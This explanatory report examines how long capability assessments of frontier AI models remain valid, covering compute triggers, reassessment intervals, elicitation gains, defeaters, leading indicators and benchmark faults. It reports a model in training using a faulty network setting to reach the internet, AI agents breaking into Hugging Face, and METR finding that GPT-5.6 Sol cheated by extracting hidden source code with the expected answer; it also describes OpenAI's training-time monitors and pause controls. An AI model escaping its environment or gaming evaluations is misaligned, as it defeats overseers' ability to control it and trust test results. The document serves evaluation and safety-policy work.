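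Anthropic did not show that its 2023 test for autonomous abilities provided the intended 6x buffer. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in 10 tries, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic chose 50% as a cautious threshold, to create the buffer. To show that a model at that threshold was still 6x in compute below the dangerous level, Anthropic would have needed results from a series of models at different levels of compute and a reliable way to extrapolate from them.

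In the October 2024 entry of its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not produce confident predictions of this kind, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving "more smoothly with scale", but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

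Anthropic was candid about this, but its reassurance assumes that abilities rise smoothly. A rough estimate of the buffer may be good enough if they do, but otherwise it may be badly wrong, and the developer will discover this only after the rise. In the same entry, Anthropic disclosed that some tests had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of substantial underestimation to be low. Still, weak elicitation makes a model look further from the danger than it is, which uses up some of the buffer, and nobody has measured how large that buffer is.

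### When compute no longer tracks ability

The early policies were written when developers improved their models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text. Reinforcement learning (RL) has since become a much larger part of development. In RL, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A model can improve greatly at the tasks it practises without more pretraining.

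Raw training compute has become a poor guide to a model's capability. The research institute Epoch AI found that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. A rule based on raw compute would not have triggered a new assessment for GPT-5, although it was more capable than GPT-4.5 on most tests of reasoning and coding.

Effective compute avoids this problem in principle, because it counts better methods as additional compute. A developer that trains GPT-5's successor with half the compute but far better methods would still record an increase. But it can no longer calculate that increase from the size of the run. It has to test the model, compare the scores with those of older models and convert the difference into compute. A "4x" trigger is then in effect a light test with its result expressed in units of compute. This can work well, but the developer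 can't tell before the test whether the model has reached the trigger.

Even effective compute can miss the effects of RL, as Anthropic's 2025 definition shows. Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining, but developers usually do most of their RL afterwards. Two checkpoints from a long RL run can therefore have the same effective compute, measured at the end of pretraining, but very different abilities. Anthropic used a calendar interval to account for later improvements, explaining that it had no more precise way to measure their effect.

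RL also improves some abilities much more than others, and an average can hide this. Suppose a developer tracks four areas with equal weight, and a round of RL on security exercises improves M's cyber performance as much as 16x more training compute would, while the other three areas don't change. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the increase is 16 to the power of 1/4, or 2x. That is below the 4x trigger, but the improvement on the task in M's claim is four times the margin. A developer making an inability claim about cyberattacks therefore has to estimate growth on cyber tasks separately.

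### Checks during training in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reorganised its checks around kinds of training work and the model's abilities, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July and a new model, Astra, had made unexpected progress in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI attributed the change to additional evidence and further evaluations. The August assessment of Astra, which was still in development, therefore lasted 25 days, less than the longest gap in the 2x schedule above.

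OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes how the company had changed its training. OpenAI had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened the research environments and extended its monitoring. It was also holding back its largest planned RL run until it had learned more about the model's behaviour from smaller runs and tests. From then on, it would require stronger evidence throughout training that the model's behaviour was aligned, meaning that the model acted as its developers intended.

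Using smaller runs to decide about a large one still carries a result forward, and it depends on the same assumption of smooth growth as the compute steps did. OpenAI's monitoring does not depend on that assumption. Its detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

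OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. It depends on the model's capabilities and the kind of work it is doing, and OpenAI gave no multiple of compute. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

OpenAI has reported one case of the system catching a problem during a run. In September, a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from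 the Chinese technology site IT之家. The same report describes a control that can stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of a command. If OpenAI had checked the model only on a schedule of compute steps, the next check might have been weeks away.

Monitoring during training records only what a model does, so it is limited evidence of what the model cannot do. An alarm can refute a claim of inability, since a model that breaks out of its test environment has shown that it can. The absence of alarms only weakly supports such a claim, because a model that spends a month on mathematics problems has no occasion to attack a network. An alarm can therefore trigger a new assessment, but the developer still has to schedule capability tests.

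OpenAI now ties its reviews to three stages, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) identifies as research in closed environments, use by its own employees, and public release. It evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model needs a safety review to advance to the next. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed going further by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. OpenAI said it is still working towards full safety cases, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation.

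METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that developers' policies already typically provided for tests before release, during training and after release. The advantage of testing by stage is that each review comes just before more people, or more powerful tools, gain access to the model. But it does little to limit how much the model changes within a stage. A long RL run in a closed environment could take M from 0.2% to well past 5% without reaching a stage boundary.

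M's developer could close that gap by repeating the 32-step task on checkpoints throughout the RL run and counting the steps each one completes. It would do a full assessment as soon as the count rose noticeably above January's. It would test more often if the count was rising quickly or the training included security exercises. The January result would apply to later checkpoints only while the count stayed close to January's, and the released version would get its own full assessment.

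## How long does an assessment last?

Elicitation methods may improve after Model M's weights are fixed. The simplest protection is to set a date by which the developer must repeat the January assessment, regardless of what happens before then.

### Why use the calendar?

Many improvements in elicitation are too small to notice. Suppose M's users improve their scaffold once a month, and each improvement is worth 12% more training compute. A test with 50 attempts could not reliably detect any one of them. After a year they compound to 1.12¹², or about 3.9x, almost all of M's 4x margin. A developer that reassesses only after a significant event would not have reassessed M that year. In the version of its safety framework that METR quotes, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving.

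A date also leaves much less to dispute, because nobody has to decide which developments matter. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test after every major algorithmic breakthrough, but a company that doesn't want to run the tests can decide that a breakthrough wasn't major, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

However, a fixed date works badly when a method spreads fast. Attackers can copy a public scaffold in an afternoon. If M's developer tests every six months and a method appears at a random moment, the next test starts three months later on average and may take another month.

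Repeating assessments every six months wastes work when little has changed. The leading companies have recently replaced their models every three to six months. A company that kept each model available for two years would have four to eight available at once, and assessing each one every six months would take 8 to 16 full assessments a year. It could avoid most of these by testing only the model that is best at the task, since weaker models usually can't do what the best one can't. The EU's Code of Practice, which METR also quotes, similarly limits its six-month update to each developer's most capable models on the market.

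A repeat test is also pointless unless the assessors bring new methods. M's weights are the same in July as in January, so if the team reruns January's prompts, scaffold and token budget, the score can differ only by chance. Between assessments, somebody has to find, build and try out new methods. The interval can be too short for that, as Anthropic found in its first year.

### Anthropic's move from three months to six

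Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, called for tests at each 4x increase in compute. It also called for tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning, tools and similar methods. If a released model turned out to be more capable than Anthropic had believed and could now pass the warning threshold, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check whether existing uses posed a serious risk. Because of the 6x buffer, Anthropic expected that in most cases it would not have to withdraw the model.

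Google chose the same interval in May 2024, "aiming" to evaluate its models for every three months "of fine-tuning progress". It gave no measure of that progress except months, so in practice this was probably a calendar rule too. Google planned to have the framework in place by early 2025. The South Korean internet company Naver also aimed for quarterly evaluations, or earlier ones if performance had increased sixfold.

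By then Anthropic had already dropped its three-month rule. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed its latest round of tests three days late, and said the extra days had let its teams refine their elicitation and produce better evaluations. Its first policy had also been ambiguous about how to measure the interval. Anthropic clarified the definition and extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It wrote in the policy's change log that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

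Anthropic missed its three-month deadline by three days, a trivial delay that it reported voluntarily, and then doubled the deadline to six months. A sceptic could object to the change, but the reason Anthropic gave is plausible, because hurried elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. However, Anthropic published no comparison of hurried and unhurried rounds, so outsiders can't judge how much the extra time improves the results. It could also have kept a light test every three months and moved only the full assessment to six.

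Under the new rule, a model needed a full assessment once "six months' worth" of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured this in calendar time for lack of a better metric. The rule covered existing models as well as new ones, so an unchanged M would have counted as "notably more capable" in July than in January because six months had passed. This is a reasonable way to treat a model whose users may have improved their methods by an unknown amount.

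Six months became a common interval between assessments. Microsoft committed to a lighter assessment of its models at least every six months, followed by a deeper one for any model with frontier capabilities. Anthropic's July 2026 policy provides for a general risk report every three to six months.

### Working out an expiry date

If a developer knew how fast elicitation was improving, it could calculate the interval. Let m be the margin in effective compute, and let g be the factor by which better elicitation multiplies M's effective compute in a year. After t years the accumulated gain is g to the power of t. The claim fails when this gain equals the margin, so

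t = ln(m) / ln(g).

The developer must start the next assessment early enough to finish it by then. If the margin takes a year to use up and the tests take a month to run, the developer must start within eleven months.

M's margin is 4x. If elicitation doubles M's effective compute every year, the January claim lasts two years. At 4x a year it lasts one year, and at 16x a year it lasts six months. The table shows how many months a claim lasts at other margins, before subtracting the time the new assessment takes.

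| Margin | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 4 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 7 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2x | 12 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 4x | 24 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| 6x | 31 | 20 | 16 | 8 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a larger margin adds less time than one might expect. Raising the margin from 4x to 6x at g = 4 adds only three and a half months. A very small margin is useless because it can run out before a new assessment is finished. With gains of 16x a year, a margin below about 1.26x runs out within a month, before anyone could finish a month-long assessment to renew the claim.

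The same formula gives the margin a claim needs if nobody can withdraw the model. Suppose someone steals M's weights and uses them for five years. At 3x a year, the elicitation gain would be 3⁵, or 243x. The gain might never get that high, since the base model limits what anyone can build on it, but a 4x margin would clearly be too small to rely on. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic allowed some headroom for theft "in the months following testing" and admitted that estimating the effect was very difficult.

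### The rates behind the published intervals

The early policies each set two triggers for reassessment, an increase in training compute and a time interval. If both are meant to keep capability gains within the same safety margin, together they imply a rate of improvement in elicitation. A developer that tests after a 4x increase in training compute or six months, whichever comes first, would be treating six months of improvements in elicitation as equivalent to 4x more training compute, or 16x (4²) a year.

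| Policy | Compute step | Interval | Implied gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 3 months | 4⁴ = 256x |
| Google, 2024 | 6x | 3 months | 6⁴ = 1,296x |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4x | 6 months | 4² = 16x |

These rates are arithmetic, and neither company gave them as its reasoning. Google came closest to putting the two units on one scale when it set its alarm to allow for "6x in effective compute or 3 months of fine-tuning", but it did not claim that the two amounts were equal.

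Probably no one believed in rates of 256x or 1,296x either. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated how fast the effective compute of frontier models had grown each year between 2018 and 2024. Larger training runs contributed 4.2x, better algorithms 2.8x and post-training enhancements 3x, which multiply to about 35x. If the post-training figure, an informal estimate, is roughly right, three months of better elicitation is worth about 1.3x and six months about 1.7x, far less than the 4x that the compute trigger allows.

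At 3x a year, M's margin would last 15 months, so Anthropic's six-month rule looks cautious for M. A model still under development can also use up its margin through further training. Under the 2023 policy, a model could have grown by just under 4x in effective compute and benefited from just under three months of better elicitation before a test was due. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 5.3x, which fits within the policy's 6x buffer. With six months of better elicitation, the total would be about 6.9x, which exceeds the buffer. When Anthropic extended the interval to six months, it also replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect the results.

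### Estimating the yearly gain

Anthropic's 3x is a poor substitute for a measurement of g because it describes what post-training added to successive frontier models, each with new weights, and averages over many kinds of task. The gain for fixed weights could be much smaller, as in METR's GPT-4 experiment, or larger on a dangerous task that the developer never trained the model to do. One of the few other figures comes from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, in which two years of work on verification improved performance as much as about 8x more training compute would, or 2.8x a year. That is close to Anthropic's estimate but covers only one method on one maths test.

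To measure g for M, the developer would test M at two dates, using the best methods available at each. It would then convert the improvement into effective compute, using scores from several models trained with different amounts of compute. In January, M gets through about 4.5 of the 32 steps on average before it fails. Suppose that in July, with newer scaffolds, it gets through about 7. If M's failure rate per step halves with every 4x in effective compute, as assumed earlier, that improvement equals doubling M's effective compute. Doubling in half a year means g = 4, and the January claim would expire the following January.

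This estimate would be very uncertain. If each step fails independently, 50 attempts at each date would give a 95% confidence interval for g of about 1 to about 17. The results would be compatible both with a claim that never expires and with one that was about to expire at the time of the July test. With 500 attempts at each date, the interval narrows to between 2.5 and 6, which puts the expiry date 9 to 18 months after the January assessment. Each round of 500 attempts could take up to 50 billion tokens. Waiting a year between tests would also help, because the gain would be larger relative to the noise. If g is 4, tests a year apart with 50 attempts at each date would narrow the interval to about 2 to 8, but by then M would have used up its margin.

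The estimate of g depends as much on the quality of the two assessments as on the number of attempts. If the January team used a clumsy scaffold, part of the measured gain will come from fixing it, and the estimate will be too high. If the July team hurries, the estimate will be too low, and the developer will set the expiry date too late. The developer also has to decide whether g includes larger token budgets. If it doesn't, someone must check separately that attackers still can't afford more than 100 million tokens per attempt.

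### One large gain instead of many small ones

The formula assumes that elicitation improves at a steady rate, but in practice it improves in jumps. A new method as powerful as verification was for GPT-3 would use up M's whole margin at once, and a larger token budget takes effect as soon as somebody pays for it.

An average rate doesn't show this. If a new method worth 16x appears once every two years on average, at random times, and nothing else improves, the average gain is 4x a year and the formula gives M's claim a life of one year. But the chance that such a method appears and makes the claim false is about 4% in the first month and 22% in the first six months. The chance that none appears in the whole first year, leaving the claim as sound as when it was made, is 61%.

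No choice of date makes the claim safe in these conditions. Testing more often doesn't make a new method less likely to appear, but it shortens the time the developer relies on a false claim. With tests every six months, the developer would rely on it for about three months on average, plus the time the test takes. Testing every three months would halve that average, provided the assessors still had time to learn the new method.

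Anthropic's 2025 policy made a similar distinction. It required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. The margin therefore had to cover ordinary progress until the next assessment, but not surprising advances. If a surprising method appears, the existing assessment immediately becomes unreliable, however recent it is.

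### Setting a date when the margin is unknown

Developers often don't know their margin, m, as Anthropic admitted about its 6x buffer. Without m, the formula can't give a date, even with a precise estimate of g.

Sometimes the developer can at least put a lower limit on the margin. If M averaged 4.5 steps over 50 attempts in January, its true failure rate per step could plausibly be as low as 14% instead of 18%. Its margin would be about 2.4x instead of 4x, and at g = 4 the claim would last about eight months instead of twelve. The developer should use the eight months, because reassessing earlier than necessary is better than relying on a false claim.

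If the lower limit is close to 1x, the developer has no evidence of any margin, and testing more often won't fix that. The developer has to run a better test or stop relying on the claim. Anthropic chose the second option in its 2025 policy. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it and apply the stronger protections.

Between these cases, the date is a matter of judgement. The 2025 policy required informal forecasts of how much widely available elicitation would improve, and of how the model would do on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. Anthropic hoped to make these forecasts good enough to use in decisions about risk. Even before they are that good, comparing each forecast with the next result shows whether the developer tends to underestimate progress. If M was forecast to reach 5 steps by July and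 reached 7, the next interval should be shorter.

When a model's margin is unknown, it is sensible to start with a short interval, perhaps three months, and a light test that uses the best new methods. If M's step count stays flat over several tests, the developer can lengthen the interval. Flat results are good evidence that small gains aren't accumulating, but they provide little evidence about the chance of a sudden large one. The developer also depends more on noticing new methods when they appear as the interval gets longer.

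## Which new methods or test faults reopen a claim?

Researchers keep publishing new prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning recipes, and nobody could run a full assessment of Model M after each one. They also find faults in tests, sometimes years after developers began to rely on those tests. M's developer has to decide in advance which new methods and test faults would reopen the January claim.

### Conditions that would defeat the claim

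Engineers who write safety cases call such a finding a defeater, meaning information that casts doubt on part of the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion might not follow even if the premises are true.

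All three can affect the claim about M. An outside team rebuts the claim if it completes the intrusion in 12% of attempts. A server that never started during the January test undermines the January score. A powerful new scaffold that nobody has tried on M undercuts the argument, because the January score is still correct but may no longer show what a skilled attacker can achieve.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, traced how defeaters affect the claims in the 2024 cyber template. Once investigators confirm a defeater, the claim it challenges becomes "unsupported", or "false" if the defeater refutes it exactly. Every claim that rests on an unsupported one also becomes unsupported, including the top-level claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A claim also stays unsupported while an investigation is undecided.

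This kind of argument is fragile because it fails if any part fails. For a fragment with seven independent components, Barrett and colleagues found that a developer would have to be 99.3% confident in each one to be 95% confident in the whole (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Small doubts about the elicitation, tasks and scoring can therefore add up to a large doubt about the claim.

The template lists eight defeaters, and two of them concern new methods. One is that developers see only part of what outsiders do to enhance a model. The other is that a sophisticated attacker may have better training data, such as a private database of software flaws. For both, Goemans and colleagues suggest a conservative threshold, which amounts to a margin. Their 2026 paper on non-model gains cites research in which specialised data helped as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute, so M's 4x margin might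 be far too small against a state.

Barrett and colleagues put the probability of these two defeaters at 62% and 73%. Their panel of experts was 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence. The estimates are more useful for deciding which defeater to investigate first.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) say that engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and have no standard for documenting them. They propose a structured record. M's developer could write such records in January, before anyone has a reason to argue that a particular finding doesn't count.

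### Watching for new methods

In the 2024 template, evaluators keep up with elicitation by watching public leaderboards for AI agents, such as SWE-bench (software repairs), MLE-bench (machine-learning engineering) and Cybench (security exercises). They also watch GitHub, where programmers share code, and the sites where researchers post papers before peer review. Goemans and colleagues' 2026 paper adds X and Reddit. For news of attacks, the template recommends working with government agencies and specialised companies, and joining the centres where organisations share threat intelligence.

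A leaderboard is hard to interpret because each entry combines a model with a scaffold. OpenAI reports that frontier models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but a rise like that mostly reflects new models. M's developer should look for entries that pair a new scaffold with a model already on the leaderboard. Code repositories are more direct evidence, since an attacker can download a working scaffold the day it is posted, while a method described in a paper may take months to reproduce.

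Threat intelligence sometimes reveals a method that attackers keep secret, though usually after someone has used it. If M runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can also look for customers who send suspicious requests and use unusually many tokens. Goemans and colleagues consider a similar combination of signals promising for cloud providers, but doubt the computation needed for misuse will stay unusual enough to stand out. An attacker who uses 100 million tokens on an intrusion will look normal once ordinary customers use that many on programming jobs.

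Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on the results, so the template requires a written protocol for revising the safety case and another for taking the system offline quickly. It attaches both to its claim about novel kinds of cyberattack, but M's developer also needs them for conventional intrusions.

Responding to a novel attack in time is difficult. Barrett and colleagues examined a claim that the developer would detect such an attack and take the system offline within seven days. This claim depends on three others, including that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. They assigned the three illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%, which give a 43% probability that all three hold if they are independent. They also thought it quite likely that some attacks would go undetected for more than a day, since attackers try to avoid notice and some software flaws go undetected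 for long periods.

### Screening a new method

Monitoring will turn up far more methods than the developer can test on the intrusion task. Four questions can narrow them down:

1. Can the attacker use the method on M?
2. Could this attacker pay for it and make it work?
3. How much does it improve M's performance on harmless tasks that resemble the intrusion?
4. Does that gain, together with earlier ones, threaten the margin?

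The developer can answer the first two questions by reading the publication, so most methods take less than an hour to review. A method that fine-tunes the weights does not apply if M's weights never leave the developer's servers and customers can't fine-tune M. The developer should keep a record of the method, because it would apply as soon as someone stole the weights or the company began to offer fine-tuning.

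Whether an attacker can use a method depends on the attacker's money, time and skill. In the 2024 template, a technical non-expert has up to $1,000 and several weeks for an operation, while a moderately resourced state has $1 million to $10 million and several months. In 2026, Goemans and colleagues described developers as moving from asking what a model can do to asking what an actor with given resources can elicit in a given time. M's claim must therefore specify an attacker, here the technical non-expert. The developer should estimate this attacker's skill generously, because a non-expert can ask an AI assistant to install and repair a published scaffold.

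To answer the third question, the developer runs M with and without the method on harmless tasks. One such task might be finding and repairing a chain of faults across several machines, which takes much of the same planning, record-keeping and command-line work as an intrusion. The developer then converts the improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. If M's failure rate per step halves each time effective compute quadruples, as assumed earlier, the gain is the square of the ratio of the old failure rate to the new one.

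The answer to the last question is uncertain because the harmless tasks only approximate the real intrusion. M's developer therefore runs a light test on the intrusion itself once the combined measured gain reaches 2x, which is half the 4x margin on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose that in February a team publishes a scaffold that keeps an organised record of every machine and password M finds, and has a second copy of M check each step before the next begins. The code is free, and the scaffold works with ordinary paid access. An attempt still fits within 100 million tokens, which cost $200 at an assumed average price of $2 per million, so the attacker can afford five attempts. On the harmless tasks, M's failure rate per step drops from 20% to 9%, a gain of (20/9)², or about 4.9x.

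This scaffold passes the screen. The same proportional improvement on the intrusion would cut M's failure rate per step from 18% to about 8%, and M would complete the task in about 7% of attempts. The developer runs the light test to check this prediction. If it is right, M will get through 10 or 11 steps on average, up from 4.5 in January, and the developer will start a full assessment.

Suppose instead that the only new development is a paper on optimising prompts automatically. The method applies to M and costs a few dollars, but it lowers M's failure rate on the harmless tasks only from 20% to 17%, a gain of about 1.4x. The paper therefore does not pass the screen, and the developer records the result without testing M on the intrusion task. With two more methods of this size, the combined gain could reach 2.7x, enough for a light test. Multiplying the gains gives a cautious estimate,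 and the developer can get a more accurate one by running all three methods together.

If several methods pass at once, the developer has to choose which to address first. Barrett and colleagues rank defeaters by how likely they are to be justified, how much they would weaken the argument and how much work they would take to resolve. A scaffold that is easy to install and gives a 5x gain on harmless tasks would come before a complicated one with a 2x gain.

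### New tools, larger budgets and lower prices

A claim can also need retesting when no new method has appeared. The 2024 template requires a test to reflect the prompts, tools and computing budget that people would realistically use, and conditions such as internet access. A change in any of these can make the January test unrepresentative.

Tools are the easiest change for the developer to handle if it adds them itself, because it can test M with them before launch. A web browser might matter little if the January scaffold already had one, while a tool that scans networks for weaknesses could matter a lot. But other companies can also connect M to tools without telling the developer. Goemans and colleagues suggest that companies whose systems are much more capable than the underlying model should run their own evaluations, but admit that these companies would be hard to find among so many.

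More inference compute can have the same effect as a new tool. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. In a 2026 post, Noam Brown, a researcher known for his work on OpenAI's reasoning models, proposed that safety policies account for inference compute. M's claim already specifies a budget, so M's developer would also have to retest before attackers can afford a larger budget.

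The developer can prepare for larger budgets more easily than for new scaffolds. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is especially promising for inference compute, because researchers are beginning to find regular relationships between compute and performance. If M's January assessors had made some attempts with a billion tokens as well as 100 million, the developer would already have some evidence of what M could do after a tenfold fall in price.

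Lower prices also let an attacker make more attempts. With $1,000, the attacker can make five attempts at $200 each. If M's success rate were just under the 5% limit, the chance of at least one success would be about 23%. At a tenth of the price, the attacker could make 50 attempts and the chance would be about 92%, even though the claim about single attempts would still be true. At the January success rate of about 0.2%, the same price cut would raise the chance from 1% to about 10%.

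M's developer sets the price, so it can run the calculation before announcing a discount. If the weights are open, the price instead depends on the hardware market and competition between hosting companies. The developer then has to check prices regularly and can't reverse a price drop.

### Safety cases that update during use

Prices and step counts are numbers, so the developer can set thresholds for them. Research on dynamic safety cases has developed this idea for aircraft, cars and other autonomous systems. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) defines a dynamic safety case as one with monitors that keep checking whether a system meets its requirements after deployment. An ordinary safety case supports the decision to deploy and can become incorrect or obsolete once the system is in use. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes the aim as keeping operational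 risk in line with the approved level.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator links a measured quantity and a threshold to a particular claim, and crossing the threshold means the claim has failed. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which give warning beforehand. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone.

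M's developer could use the leading indicators below. Their thresholds are stricter than those in UL 4600 because the developer would have to respond while the claim may still be true.

| Quantity | January value | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined gain from new methods on harmless tasks | 1x | 2x | Light test with those methods |
| Price of 100 million tokens | $200 | $100 | Light test with a larger budget |
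| Tools connected to M | January's list | Any new tool that acts on other computers | Light test before launch |
| Average steps completed in the intrusion | 4.5 | 7 | Full assessment |
| Faults in failed attempts | None known | Any fault that could hide a success | Repair and rerun |

Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim may fail while every indicator attached to it looks normal, and that a large safety case has too many claims to attach an indicator to each. They propose a second layer of monitors to check the indicators. If someone completed a real intrusion with M while every number in the table stayed below its threshold, the developer would know that the table was inadequate.

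Some researchers use monitoring data to adjust their confidence in a claim instead of applying a yes-or-no threshold. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes earlier work in which engineers update a prior probability using counts of events during operation, then use the result to reassess the risk. The approach suits a fleet of cars that reports every unexpected braking. M's developer has much less to count, because an attacker who finds a better scaffold will not report it. A month without warnings should therefore raise the developer's confidence in the claim about M only slightly.

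### Faults that make a model look too weak

Test faults threaten an inability claim when they cause a success to be recorded as a failure. OpenAI found many such faults in SWE-bench Verified, which companies had used since August 2024 to measure how well models repair real software. A model receives the code and a description of a problem, then writes a change. Hidden tests then check whether the change fixes the problem without breaking anything else.

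OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. The tests required details of one particular solution in 35.5% and checked for functions that the description never mentioned in 18.8%, while 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

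In one case, the tests imported get_annotation, a function the original programmer had happened to write. They rejected correct solutions that had no function of that name, although the description never mentioned it. In another, the tests checked all three faults that the original change had fixed in a mathematical function, but the description covered only one.

The 59.4% fault rate comes from problems OpenAI selected because a strong model had trouble with them, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. But an inability claim relies on failures as evidence, so the fault rate among failures is the one that matters. Suppose the danger threshold is solving half of a set of 20 security exercises, and a model solves 8, or 40%. The inability claim holds. If faults are as common among its 12 failures as in OpenAI's sample, about 7 of those exercises are invalid. The model has then solved 8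 of the 13 sound exercises, or 62%, and the results no longer support the claim.

Security exercises are probably less prone to this fault, since the solver either finds the hidden string or doesn't. They can still have broken servers, missing files or time limits that are too short. A simulated network might also record progress only along the route its designer expected, so a model that got in another way would score zero.

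SWE-bench Verified had faults even though three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before release, and OpenAI had kept 500. Later reviewers had an advantage because they knew which problems a strong model kept failing. M's assessors can likewise look for test faults by reading the logs of failed attempts, starting with those that ended at the same step.

OpenAI also found the opposite fault, which is that the models had seen some of the problems in training. Every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an undisclosed parameter called edit_only, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

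Memorised answers make a model look too strong, which doesn't by itself undermine an inability claim. But they can hide faulty tests that lower scores, so a plausible total score is poor evidence that a test works. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty tests lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, and the best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like ordinary slow progress.

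OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It later had to audit SWE-Bench Pro as well, using an automated process that reviewed models' attempts and the records of their failures. A developer that replaces a faulty test can't assume its claim holds until the new test has had the same checks as the old one.

### When a correction changes the result

A claim can also depend on a calculation made after the test. METR estimates time horizons by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. If h is the model's 50% horizon, t is the length of a task in human working time and β is the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

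p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

On 3 March 2026, METR removed a term from its fitting procedure that had made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The mistake had also generally made 80% horizons too short, so it had understated strong models' capability on that measure while overstating it at 50%.

Suppose, for example, that the faulty fit gives a hypothetical model a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a steepness of 0.6, and the corrected fit gives 10 hours and 0.7. The 80% horizon rises from about 71 to 83 minutes, while the predicted success rate on a 40-hour task falls from 33% to 27%. The correction weakens a claim that the model can't reliably do 75-minute tasks and strengthens a claim that it seldom succeeds at very long ones.

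METR also showed how much other reasonable choices change the estimate. It refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's real performance was worse than that, yet the refit lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Its suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person 8 hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest.

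METR made its correction without running the models again, because it had kept the results of individual attempts and could recalculate every horizon from them. M's developer should keep the same records, because re-scoring old attempts takes much less work than making new ones.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was harder to repair. The model often cheated, meaning that it exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbids (METR, 2026). In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. The estimated 50% horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

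| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
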